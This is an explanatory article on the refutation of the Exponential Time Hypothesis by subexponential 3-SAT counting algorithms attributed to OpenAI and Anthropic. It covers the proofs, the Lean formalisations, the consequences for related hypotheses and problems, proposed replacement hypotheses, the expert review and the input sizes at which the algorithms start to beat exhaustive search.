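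Part of the improvement comes from how the two methods handle derivatives. In the interpolation algorithm, choosing q variables out of n introduces a factor of log log n in the exponent. The tensor-network method limits the total weight of the mode variables, which gives a number of terms whose exponent has no such factor.

The interpolation algorithm is easier to check on small cases. Its recovery formula works for all polynomials up to the given degree, so a reader can test it separately from the groups and measurements, by hand for three variables or by computer for seven. The construction of the designs is the difficult part to verify. In the tensor-network method, a proof must also track binary digits through every level, because precision one digit too low at a single point could make the final count wrong.

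Theorem D.1 is a self-contained statement about networks, so researchers can apply it without following the recursion. Strassle and Subercaseaux use it to count the solutions of constraints much more general than clauses. Each constraint can be any Boolean circuit on up to n^(9/10) variables, provided that the average variable occurs in a bounded number of constraints. The circuit replaces the clause table, and the running time is still 2^O(n/√log n), up to polynomial factors.

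Szeider found that the computer-checked statement in OpenAI's formal verification has a weaker bound and does not include the sharper exponents. The weaker bound is still subexponential, so it is enough to refute ETH.

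## Why the running time contradicts the exponential lower bound

ETH states that there is a fixed δ > 0 for which every 3-SAT algorithm takes at least 2^(δn) time. For every δ > 0, the running time in OpenAI's Theorem 1.1 is less than 2^(δn) once n is large enough, so no such δ exists.

### The proof

For 3-CNF formulas, there are constants c and C for which the running time is at most

(n+m)^c · 2^(C · n log log n/√log n).

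Take any δ above 0. For large enough n, both factors are below 2^(δn/2), so their product is below 2^(δn).

The exponent of the second factor, divided by n, is C · log log n/√log n. This tends to 0 because √x grows faster than log x, where x = log n, so it stays below δ/2 once n is large enough.

The first factor depends on m, the number of clauses, so the proof needs an upper bound on m. Any three variables allow eight different three-literal clauses, since each variable can occur with or without a negation. With shorter clauses included, n variables allow at most 2n³ different clauses. Deleting repeated clauses does not change which assignments satisfy the formula, so the first factor is at most (3n³)^c. Written as a power of 2, this bound has exponent c · log₂(3n³), which grows only as fast as log n. With a million variables and c = 10, the exponent is 614, while δn/2 is 50,000 for δ =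 0.1.

Small inputs do not affect the argument, because a constant bounds the running time on all of them. Only finitely many different formulas have fewer variables than the size at which both bounds start to hold.

The size of C does not matter either, because a larger C only increases the n at which the second factor drops below 2^(δn). With C = 1, δ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, this happens near n = 10^3517, where log n is about 8,100, its square root is 90, and log log n is 9. Changing either δ to 0.01 or C to 10 moves the crossing to an n with about 920,000 digits. Using base-2 logarithms in the first example would move it to about n = 10^6177.

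### One algorithm for every δ

The proof uses the same algorithm for every δ, which is more than a refutation of ETH requires. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) separates the original conjecture from two weaker versions. Refuting the original requires only some algorithm for each δ, and these can all be different. Uniform ETH states only that no single algorithm runs in 2^(o(n)) time. A separate algorithm for each δ would not automatically refute it, because there might be no way to combine them into one.

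If ε stays fixed in the sparsification step, the clause-product form refutes only the original conjecture, but it also refutes uniform ETH if ε shrinks as n grows.

Strongly uniform ETH is weaker still. It rules out a subexponential algorithm only if one can compute, for every whole number j, an input size from which the exponent is at most n/j. OpenAI's bound is an explicit formula, so anyone who knows C can compute these sizes, and this version is therefore false too.

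### SETH and the counting version

SETH implies ETH, so SETH fails as well. Theorem 1.1 also contradicts SETH directly, because the exponent is o(n) for every fixed clause width k. The constant C may grow with k, but SETH fixes k before n grows, so a larger C only raises the n at which the running time drops below SETH's lower bound. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* states Anthropic's bound with one constant for all k and an exponent of order k² · n log log n/√log n. If that constant were 1, the exponent for n = 2^(10^10) would reach n at a clause width of about 55.

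The refutation does not cover formulas with clauses of unlimited width. Marek Cygan and colleagues hypothesized that no algorithm solves these in 2^((1−ε)n) time, up to a factor polynomial in m, for any fixed ε > 0. SETH implied this hypothesis, and Brunner and colleagues note that it remains open. Splitting the long clauses does not settle it, because a formula with n clauses of n literals each would gain about n² variables.

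The counting version of ETH, #ETH, is the hypothesis that counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-CNF formula takes exponential time. Since counting can be much harder than deciding, #ETH could have been true even if ETH was false. But OpenAI's algorithm and the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) both count satisfying assignments in subexponential time, so #ETH is false too.

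Another variant, Gap-ETH, concerns approximation. It states that it takes exponential time even to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. An algorithm that decides satisfiability can tell these two cases apart, so Gap-ETH also fails, as Manurangsi (2016, revised October 2026) notes in *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph*.

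### Problems that gain a subexponential algorithm

Another problem also has a subexponential algorithm if a computer can quickly rewrite each instance of size n as a 3-CNF formula with O(n) variables. If the formula has 20n variables, for example, the exponent is about 20 times larger, which is still o(n). The number of clauses can be any polynomial in n, because the general bound does not limit the ratio of clauses to variables.

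A standard example is vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether a graph with n vertices has a set of at most k vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The formula has a variable for each vertex, true if the vertex is in the set, and a clause x_u ∨ x_v for each edge between vertices u and v. It must also ensure that at most k variables are true, which is harder to express because this condition involves all the variables at once.

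The formula can enforce this limit by describing a circuit that adds up the variables, with a new variable for each intermediate result. Adding them one at a time to a running total of about log₂ n binary digits would take on the order of n log n new variables. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* instead adds the variables in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, so most additions involve short numbers. For 1,024 vertices, this takes 512 additions of one-digit numbers, 256 of two-digit numbers, and so on up to a single addition of ten-digit numbers. That makes 2,036 one-digit additions, fewer than two per vertex. Each takes about five logic gates, so the formula needs about ten new variables per vertex, plus a few for comparing the total with k.

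Vertex cover therefore has an algorithm with the same bound as 3-SAT, 2^O(n log log n/√log n). The bound also holds for finding a largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them, because the vertices outside a vertex cover always form an independent set. Finding a largest clique is the same problem after swapping edges and non-edges. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) also includes set cover with sets of bounded size among the problems that become subexponential.

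Exact-One Hitting Set shows how counting can reduce the number of variables. Given a family of subsets of r elements, the problem is to select elements so that each subset contains exactly one of them. Short clauses can forbid selecting two elements from the same subset, but requiring at least one takes clauses that can be as long as the subsets. Splitting those clauses could add on the order of r² variables.

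*Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* first discards redundant subsets until at most r + 1 remain. It then adds a row of variables z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, with one step between neighboring variables for each remaining subset. Selecting an element of a subset forces the two z's at that subset's step to be equal. The algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of two formulas. Both set z₀ to 0, but the first sets the last z to 0 and the second sets it to 1. If a selection hits every subset, all the z's must be equal, so it adds one assignment to the first count and none to the second. If it misses a subset, the z's can change at that step, and the selection adds equally to both counts. The first count minus the second is therefore the number of solutions. For the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the counts are 6 and 4, and the two solutions are {2} and {1, 3}. Each formula has at most 2r variables,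 so the running time is subexponential in r.

For Max-k-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, the gain depends on the density, which is the number of clauses per variable. The problem can be encoded as a formula with one new variable per clause, recording whether an assignment satisfies that clause, and a sum over these variables. If the density is bounded, this takes O(n) variables. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) concludes that the refutation of ETH also refutes the hypothesis that sparse Max-k-SAT is hard, but does not affect the corresponding hypothesis for formulas of any density.

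### Why n log n variables are too many

OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of about √log n / log log n. A translation that multiplies the number of variables by log n more than cancels this saving. Replacing n with n log n in the exponent gives approximately

n log n · log log n/√log n = n · √log n · log log n.

The exponent exceeds n, and its ratio to n grows as n increases. If the hidden constants are 1 and the logarithms are natural, the exponent is about 45n for n around 10^43. A translation gives a subexponential algorithm through Theorem 1.1 only if its number of variables grows more slowly than n√log n/log log n.

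Problems that require a connected solution run into this difficulty. In connected vertex cover, the cover must form a single connected piece of the graph. Clauses that only involve neighbouring vertices cannot enforce this, because two separate pieces can each satisfy them. One workaround is to number the chosen vertices and require each of them, except one starting vertex, to have a chosen neighbour with a smaller number. Following these neighbours always leads back to the starting vertex, so the chosen vertices are connected. But a number between 1 and n has about log₂ n binary digits, so the formula needs on the order of n log n variables. Gaspers observes that such encodings gain nothing from the new algorithms.

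Vertex cover can now be solved in subexponential time, while Gaspers's algorithm for connected vertex cover takes about 1.6444^n steps. For connected dominating set, where every vertex must be in the connected set or next to it, Gaspers lowers the time from 1.8619^n to 1.6991^n in polynomial space. Improving the base is still useful for these problems.

In the post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman as two more problems for which the result offers nothing new. Their best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n time, respectively. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of n given integers add up to a target. In hard cases the integers have on the order of n digits, so a circuit that adds them needs on the order of n² variables. Travelling Salesman is the problem of finding a shortest tour through n cities. Storing all the cities'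 positions in the tour takes n log₂ n bits, and adding up the distances requires more variables.

### Nondeterministic machines and circuits

A nondeterministic Turing machine can have several possible next steps, and it accepts an input if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. An ordinary machine can simulate t steps of it by trying every sequence of choices, which takes 2^O(t) time. Strassle and Subercaseaux prove that 2^O(t/√log t) time is enough for machines with any fixed number of tapes.

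Translating the machine's computation into a 3-CNF formula would not give this result, because the most compact known translation has O(t log t) variables. Applying the tensor-network bound to that formula gives 2^O(t√log t), which is worse than trying every sequence. The circuit constraints avoid the additional logarithm because the gates inside a circuit do not need separate variables in the tensor network. Fortnow mentions an earlier observation by Subercaseaux that gave an exponent of order t(log log t)³/√log t.

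*Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) credits Schlesinger with a proof that achieves the bound of Strassle and Subercaseaux in polynomial space and covers randomised machines. The paper itself extends the simulation to quantum machines and reduces the memory to order t/√log t.

These simulations apply to every problem in NP, but the saving is relative to t, the number of steps the nondeterministic machine takes. For Travelling Salesman, just writing down a tour takes on the order of n log n steps, so the simulation's exponent is at least about n√log n, compared with n for the best known algorithm.

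The counting algorithms also lead to new lower bounds on circuit size. The argument, which goes back to Williams, assumes that small circuits can describe satisfying assignments of certain enormous formulas. A nondeterministic machine could then guess such a circuit and use the fast counting algorithm to check that the assignment satisfies every clause. The machine would then solve some problems faster than a known theorem about nondeterministic machines allows, so the assumption must be false. OpenAI's paper proves that some problem in E^NP needs on the order of m√log m two-input gates for infinitely many input lengths m. E^NP is the class of problems that a machine can solve in 2^O(m) time if it can look up the answers to NP problems. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* proves nearly the same bound for circuits whose AND and OR gates can have any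 number of inputs.

### Lower bounds that depended on ETH

A proof that ETH implies a lower bound is still valid, but it no longer supports the bound because ETH is false. As Szeider notes, this applies to every lower bound that assumes ETH or SETH. Some of these bounds are now known to be false. For example, ETH implied that vertex cover takes 2^(δn) time for some fixed δ > 0, and the new algorithm contradicts this.

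Other lower bounds derived from ETH and SETH may still be true. ETH implied that no algorithm can find a clique of k vertices in a graph with n vertices in f(k) · n^(o(k)) time, for any computable function f, and the 3-SAT algorithm does not provide one. The orthogonal vectors problem asks whether two of n given 0–1 vectors have no position where both are 1. SETH implied that no algorithm can solve it in n^(2−ε) time, for any fixed ε above 0, once the vectors have more than about log n positions. The proof translates satisfiability into orthogonal vectors by splitting the variables into two halves and making one vector for each assignment of each half. A faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors would therefore give a faster one for satisfiability, but not the other way around.

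The refutation leaves P versus NP open, since P = NP would require an exponent of O(log n). The table lists several intermediate goals from Fortnow's post and a list of fallback hypotheses by Brunner and colleagues.

| Exponent of a 3-SAT algorithm | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| o(n) | ETH is false (now proved) |
| n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above 0 | The Satisfiability Hypothesis is false |
| n^(o(1)) | Every problem in NP has a subexponential algorithm |
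| (log n)^c for some constant c | Every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, with an exponent that is a power of log n |
| O(log n) | P = NP |

The third row requires such a small exponent because translations between NP problems can turn an instance of size n into a formula with n² or n¹⁰ variables. An exponent of n^(o(1)) still has that form after any such increase.

### Replacement hypotheses

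Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt. They prove it is equivalent to Weak ETH, which states that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. Manurangsi proposed the same statement as Almost-ETH on 27 October, a day after OpenAI's announcement.

The equivalence uses sparsification with ε = n^(−δ) for a small constant δ > 0. This produces 2^O(n^(1−δ)) formulas, each with O(n^(1+Cδ)) clauses, for some constant C. If an algorithm saves a fixed power of the formula's size in the exponent, the saving outweighs the additional clauses when δ is small enough.

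Many old proofs then carry over with a slightly weaker conclusion. If a translation turns a formula whose variables and clauses total s into an instance of size N, where N is about s^b, then SH rules out algorithms for the new problem whose running time has an exponent of N^(1/b−ε). The table gives four of the examples that Brunner and colleagues list.

| Problem | Size after translation | Running time excluded by ETH | Running time excluded by SH |
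|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | s | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Hamiltonian cycle in planar graphs | s² | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Terrain guarding | s³ | 2^(o(n^(1/3))) | 2^(n^(1/3−ε)) |
| k × k clique | s/log s | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

The last row of the table, k × k clique, has a lower bound that SH cannot replace. The vertices form k rows of k, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. There are k^k, or 2^(k log₂ k), ways to choose the vertices. ETH implied that no algorithm does much better than trying them all, but SH does not even rule out a running time of 2^O(k).

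Szeider therefore proposed the old bound for this problem as a separate hypothesis. Molter explains why the new algorithms do not refute it. Numbering the vertices in each row takes only k log₂ k variables, but the clauses that forbid unconnected pairs then get longer as k grows. Using one variable for each vertex keeps the clauses short but requires k² variables. The tensor-network method would refute the hypothesis only for graphs in which nearly every pair of rows has all its possible edges.

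Molter examines a still weaker assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which states that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in F(k) · n^c time for a computable function F and a fixed c. To prove a lower bound for another problem, one translates clique into instances of that problem whose parameter p, such as the treewidth, is at most g(k) · log₂ n for some computable function g. If an algorithm for that problem had an exponent of at most p/g(k) once p passed some threshold, its exponential factor would be at most 2^(log₂ n) = n. Smaller values of p would add only a factor that depends on k, provided that this threshold is computable. The result would be a clique algorithm that the assumption rules out. Molter uses this method to recover many of the old bounds for algorithms with computable thresholds, including an exponent of order t for independent set on graphs of treewidth t.

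Li proposed a family of hypotheses closer to the new running time. Each hypothesis rules out running times with exponent L/(log L)^c for CNF formulas of length L, where c is a constant. The new algorithms achieve an exponent of L/√(log L). Brunner and colleagues note that this makes the hypotheses false for c below 1/2 and leaves them open for c of 1/2 or more.

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues for lower bounds that don't depend on a hypothesis. It notes that another standard conjecture failed in the same month, when Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams found an O(n^1.9992) algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The paper proves its lower bounds for constant-depth circuits, which are much more restricted than the algorithms that ETH covered.

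## Checking the result: the Lean statement and the independent proofs

A reader can check that ETH is false without following every step of OpenAI's paper. OpenAI also published a computer-checkable version of the proof in the formal language Lean, and Anthropic did the same for its own algorithm. The reader still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean files is about 3-SAT and running time. Since October, other researchers have written shorter proofs for people to read.

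### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and the rules of logic. Papers for human readers skip steps that seem obvious, but the kernel rejects any proof with a missing step. It checks proofs the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote them.

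A Lean proof can use axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three standard axioms, and a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. If an author leaves part of a proof unfinished, Lean fills the gap with a special axiom, which appears in the list.

The kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Popular AI points out that Lean's documentation treats this as a separate question from whether the proof is valid. If a file defined a satisfying assignment as one that makes at least one clause true, instead of all of them, Lean would still accept valid proofs about that definition, but they would not be about 3-SAT. A test on a small formula would reveal the mistake. For (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), the faulty definition gives 7 satisfying assignments instead of 5.

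Checking the meaning of the Lean statement is much less work than checking the proof, because a reader only has to study the final theorem and the definitions it uses.

### The formal theorem

OpenAI's formal theorem is about a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. In ordinary notation, its content is roughly this. For every clause width k there are a machine and constants c and C such that, for every k-CNF formula with n variables and an encoding of length L, the machine

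- outputs the exact number of satisfying assignments
- takes at most c · L^c · 2^(C · n(log log n)²/√log n) steps
- uses at most c · L^c cells of its tape.

The encoding is the string of symbols that represents the formula on the tape. Each variable's index has about log₂ n binary digits, so a reasonable encoding of a formula with n variables and m clauses has length L at most a constant times (n + m) log n. A polynomial in L is therefore also bounded by a polynomial in n + m, as in Theorem 1.1.

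Small changes to such a theorem can make it trivial. The table lists four that a reader should rule out.

| Faulty version | Why it would not refute ETH |
|---|---|
| C may depend on n | Exhaustive search satisfies the bound if C is large enough for each n |
| Each n may have its own machine | The machine for n could store the answers for all formulas with n variables and look them up |
| The encoding has at least 2^n symbols | Exhaustive search takes only polynomial time in L |
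| One step can do arithmetic and bitwise operations on numbers of any length | A machine of this kind can count satisfying assignments in a polynomial number of steps |

A Turing machine avoids the last problem because it changes only one symbol on each tape per step.

Lean's main mathematics library defines both division by 0 and the logarithm of 0 as 0, so the exponent n(log log n)²/√log n, normally undefined for n = 1, is 0 there. This is harmless here because a machine can count the satisfying assignments of a formula with one variable in polynomial time.

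The theorem proves more than a refutation of ETH requires, since it covers exact counting and limits the tape space.

Stefan Szeider of TU Wien read the Lean statement with these questions in mind. On 27 October, Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reported that Szeider expected the result to hold, but that researchers still had to confirm what the formal statement meant. In a note published the same day, Szeider concludes that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker but still subexponential bound. He does not assess the proof in the note, since Lean checks that part.

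### Why the weaker exponent is enough

The exponent in the Lean theorem has (log log n)² where the general bound in Theorem 1.1 has log log n. It matches the exponent of the parity form in the body of OpenAI's paper, not that of the tensor-network method in Appendix D.

To refute ETH, the exponent divided by n has to tend to 0. If u stands for log log n, this ratio is a constant times

u² / e^(u/2).

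The ratio rises at first but tends to 0, because the exponential in the denominator eventually outgrows the square. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, the ratio peaks at about 2.2 when n is about 5 · 10^23. It falls below 0.1 when n has about 2.6 million digits, compared with about 3,500 digits for the bound in Theorem 1.1. This delay does not affect the refutation.

The difference does matter for results that use the tensor-network method. According to Popular AI, the documentation of OpenAI's Lean files did not list the sharper exponent among the results they cover as of 27 October. Molter presents a consequence of Theorem D.1 for the k × k clique problem as conditional on that theorem. Strassle and Subercaseaux also use Theorem D.1 in their simulation of nondeterministic machines. An error in Appendix D could therefore affect these results, but ETH would still be disproved.

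### Anthropic's proof and the clique sum

An internal Claude research model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic, the model had no human input and produced 14 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Hexagon, the preprint site that hosts the paper, labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts".

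Anthropic also formalised its result in Lean. The two companies worked independently and their algorithms differ, so a mistake in one proof is unlikely to affect the other. Either proof, if correct, is enough to refute ETH.

Anthropic's algorithm reduces counting to one algebraic problem, which Majdoddin calls the clique sum. It has K nodes, with an edge between every two of them. Each edge carries a string of λ bits, and each node has a table with one number for every combination of the strings on its K − 1 edges. For each way of setting all the strings, every table supplies one entry. The clique sum multiplies these K entries and adds up the products:

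Z = ∑ W₁ · W₂ · … · W_K.

It is a tensor network of K tables in which every two tables share λ bits. There are S = λK(K − 1)/2 bits in total, so adding up all the products directly takes about 2^S steps.

For an example with three nodes and one bit per edge, take the formula

(x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ z).

Each clause is a node, and each pair of clauses shares one variable, which is the bit on the edge between them. A clause's table has a 1 where the clause is true and a 0 where it is false. Summing y out of the first two tables leaves a table for x and z with the entries 1, 1, 1 and 2, where the 2 is for x = z = 1. The third clause removes the case x = z = 0, so Z = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Z counts the four assignments in which at least two variables are true.

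The entries can be integers other than 0 and 1. If a true clause has the entry 10 and a false one has the entry 1, an assignment that satisfies j clauses adds 10^j to the sum. In the example, Z is then 4301. We can read from its digits that four assignments satisfy three clauses, three satisfy two, none satisfies exactly one, and one satisfies none. Majdoddin uses integer tables to count the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j. This takes subexponential time when the number of clauses is proportional to n.

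For a larger formula, the clauses form K groups, one per node, and the strings carry the values of variables that different groups share. As in the tensor-network method, a variable that occurs in many groups needs copies and equality tests. For formulas of bounded density, S is proportional to n, so an algorithm that takes 2^(eS) steps for a fixed e above 0 is still exponential in n. Contracting the network two tables at a time gives an e of about 4/9. To refute ETH, e has to shrink towards 0 as K grows.

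### Replacing two links with one

The algorithm lowers e by rewriting several links at once as a signed sum, some of whose terms can be negative. The smallest case has four nodes, arranged in a square:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | A | B |
| Bottom | C | D |

The two diagonal edges, A–D and B–C, cross. Suppose that each carries one bit, and that every node has its own copy of the bit on its diagonal, called a, b, c and d. The network then needs two equality tests, a = d and b = c. If we write a test in brackets for the number that is 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise, then

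[a = d] · [b = c] = ½ · E · (s(a,b) · s(c,d) + s(a,c) · s(b,d)).

Here E is 1 if a + b + c + d is even and 0 if it is odd. The factor s(x,y) is −1 if x and y are both 1, and 1 otherwise. If exactly one of the two tests fails, the sum of the bits is odd, so E and the right-hand side are both 0. In all other cases E is 1, and the table shows four of these cases.

| a, d | b, c | s(a,b) · s(c,d) | s(a,c) · s(b,d) | Half the sum |
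|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If both tests hold, both products are 1. If both fail, the products have opposite signs and cancel.

In the first term, s(a,b) involves only the top row and s(c,d) only the bottom row. E requires a + b and c + d to be both even or both odd. So once the algorithm has merged each row into a single table, the diagonals link the rows through one bit instead of two. The second term does the same for the columns.

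This saves no work yet, because two terms with two values each make four cases, as many as the original two bits. The identity comes from the multiplication of complex numbers, which have two components. The octonions, a number system with eight components, give a similar identity, called the eight-square identity, for edges with three bits. It still has only two terms, but each links the merged tables through three bits instead of six. That makes 2 · 8 = 16 cases instead of 64. Adolf Hurwitz proved in 1898 that identities of this type exist only for one, two, four and eight components.

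For longer strings, the algorithm can apply the identity separately to each block of three bits. With six bits per edge there are two blocks, and therefore four terms. At least half of the blocks in every term favour the rows, or at least half favour the columns, and the algorithm merges whichever suits more of them. Suppose that one block favours each, and that it merges the rows. The links between the rows then have

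- 12 bits from the vertical edges, A–C and B–D
- 3 bits from the block that favours the rows
- 6 bits from the block that favours the columns.

The merged tables therefore have 2^21 entries, and the work for all four terms is about 2^23. Without the identity, all four edges between the rows would keep their six bits, and the tables would have 2^24 entries.

For strings of any length, with N = 2^λ, the same calculation gives N^(23/6) steps. Majdoddin obtains this value by assuming that two N × N matrices can be multiplied in about N² steps. With the best current matrix multiplication, the calculation gives about N^3.93 steps. Every method that contracts the four tables two at a time needs at least N⁴ steps. The improvement is small, but it shows that rewriting the links can take fewer steps than any order of contraction.

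### Repeating the step on larger grids

Anthropic's algorithm repeats this step on much larger grids. A grid with K rows and K columns has K² nodes. Merging either each row or each column leaves a clique sum with K nodes. The algorithm applies the same method to the smaller clique sum until there are few enough nodes to calculate it directly.

Each additional level squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and multiplies e, the exponent per bit, by a constant below 1. Majdoddin gives this constant as 1/√2 for the identities in Appendix B of Anthropic's paper, which work on longer blocks than the eight-square identity. Ignoring lower-order terms, the exponent changes as follows.

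| Levels added | Number of nodes | Exponent per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | K | e |
| 1 | K² | 0.71e |
| 2 | K⁴ | 0.50e |
| 4 | K^16 | 0.25e |
| 6 | K^64 | 0.125e |

Two levels halve the exponent and multiply the logarithm of the number of nodes by four. The exponent is therefore proportional to 1 divided by the square root of this logarithm. If the number of nodes is a fixed power of m, the number of clauses, and S is proportional to m, the running time is

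2^O(m/√log m).

At bounded density this has the same form as OpenAI's bound, but the square root arises differently. In OpenAI's tensor-network method, it comes from the number of ways to write an integer as a sum of smaller ones.

Several people outside Anthropic have recalculated how much computation this recursion takes. Majdoddin's model exactly reproduces a value that Szeider calculated, and it agrees with figures that Tulsyan derived from Anthropic's Lean files. This suggests that readers can follow the algorithm closely enough to calculate with it. However, Majdoddin used Anthropic's own Claude models to search for proofs and write the calculation scripts.

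### Shorter proofs

A proof that only refutes ETH can be much simpler than either company's paper. Its algorithm does not need to count satisfying assignments, save memory or avoid randomness, and any running-time exponent of the form o(n) is enough.

Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon University and Shiva Kintali both posted such proofs within two days of OpenAI's announcement. Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that they aimed for simplicity rather than the best bounds, and he recommended starting with O'Donnell's paper. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH was false.

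Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with a proof of only 18 pages. They call it "elementary and self-contained" in their opening sentence, which Cook (2026) quotes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore constructions and turn sketches into formal proofs, but write that the main ideas behind the constructions are their own.

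### Which ingredients recur

OpenAI's two algorithms and Anthropic's show which ideas a refutation can do without.

| Ingredient | Interpolation algorithm | Tensor-network method | Anthropic's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter T and interpolation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recursion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sparsification | For dense formulas | For dense formulas | For dense formulas |
| Parity checks | Only in the parity form | For dense formulas | For dense formulas |

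Anthropic's algorithm uses signed identities instead of interpolation, so interpolation is not essential, though it seems central in OpenAI's paper. Recursion and parity checks are not essential either, since the clause-product form of the interpolation algorithm uses neither.

All three replace the original sum with many others that are easier to compute. Individual terms in these sums may not correspond to any assignment of the original formula. In the interpolation algorithm, a clause polynomial can equal 2, and in Anthropic's identity a term can be −1 when both equality tests fail. The errors cancel only when the algorithm combines all the terms.

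This may be why the algorithms are hard to understand even for people who accept the proofs. In the article by Science Official, Clément Canonne of the University of Sydney distinguishes proving that ETH is false from understanding why. "We have no idea why yet," he said.

### The expert review

OpenAI announced the result and a plan for outside experts to study and explain it. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that the company had already handed the work to experts it calls "shepherds". Williams leads the ETH group, which also includes Impagliazzo and Paturi. 许 writes that OpenAI did not pay the three or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements.

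The group rewrote the first version of the proof, which even Impagliazzo found unreadable, before OpenAI published it. They wrote in an open letter that the result could "change an important part of theoretical computer science".

Magnus Wahlström of Royal Holloway, University of London, was uncomfortable with how the result came out. Wahlström called the trend "mathematics done by press" and warned that companies' private models can suddenly overturn months of researchers' work. Wahlström also said that one should not complain about having too many interesting breakthroughs to digest, according to Science Official.

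As of 29 October, 许 reported, the reviewers planned to set up a working group to write a proof that people can read in full. They also planned to review it at an online meeting before the end of 2026 and to meet in person in 2027.

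## How large the input must be before the algorithm beats exhaustive search

OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula that a computer could store. It uses its new method only if the input is large enough for the algorithm's parameters to pass certain tests, and otherwise it tries all assignments. Even when the tests are passed, the proved bound on the running time can still be above 2^n, so the input must be larger still before the algorithm provably takes fewer than 2^n steps.

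### When the new method starts

OpenAI's paper does not state the input size at which either of its algorithms starts to beat exhaustive search. Szeider calculated both sizes from the paper's parameter choices, using exact integer arithmetic. The interpolation algorithm runs an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than about 2^(1.09 · 10^10) variables, a number with about 3.3 billion decimal digits, whatever the formula's density. Majdoddin attributes this to the tests in the paper's equation 2.19, which the parameters fail when the number of variables, n, is below this threshold. If the constant factors were 1, the limit on group size would take effect once n had about 25,000 digits, so most of the threshold's size comes from the constants in the construction.

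For the tensor-network method, the test is simple enough to follow by hand. Let λ be the base-2 logarithm of n + m, rounded up. The recursion sorts its evaluation points by how often 2 divides them, and it uses

u = λ/2^17, rounded down,

different values of this number. It needs at least one. Since 2^17 is 131,072, u is 0 whenever λ is 131,071 or less, and the method then adds up all the products directly. A formula with a million variables and 4.26 million clauses has λ = 23, far too small. The recursion can start only when n + m exceeds 2^131071, which is the threshold that Szeider gives for Appendix D.

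OpenAI's paper also requires u to be at least λ^(4/5). Since u is about λ/2^17, λ must then be at least 2^85, and the number of variables and clauses would have about 10^25 digits. Tulsyan, who evaluated both companies' algorithms in a note of 29 October, treats this condition as a hypothesis of the proof. Majdoddin sets it aside because it only serves to make 2^u larger than certain fixed powers of λ, and a u of a few hundred is enough for that. If Tulsyan is right, the thresholds below for the tensor-network method are too low, but they are still valid lower bounds.

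### How the threshold depends on the hidden constant

The general bound in Theorem 1.1 has an exponent of C · n · log log n/√log n, with natural logarithms, and OpenAI's paper gives no value for C. Dias and Lima therefore calculated where the bound drops below 2^n for several possible values. If x stands for log n, the bound is below 2^n when

C · log x < √x.

For C = 3 and x = 288, the left side is 16.989 and the right side is 16.971, so the bound is still above 2^n. At x = 289 the left side is 16.999 and the right side is exactly 17. The two sides are equal at about x = 288.96, and e^288.96 is about 10^125.5. For all larger n the bound stays below 2^n.

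At bounded density the exponent is C · n/√log n, and the condition is simply that log n exceeds C².

| C | General bound is below 2^n for n above | Bounded-density bound is below 2^n for n above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10^32 | 55 |
| 3 | 10^126 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 10^556 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 10^3,517 | 3 × 10^43 |
| 20 | 10^20,035 | 10^174 |
| 50 | 10^181,956 | 10^1,086 |

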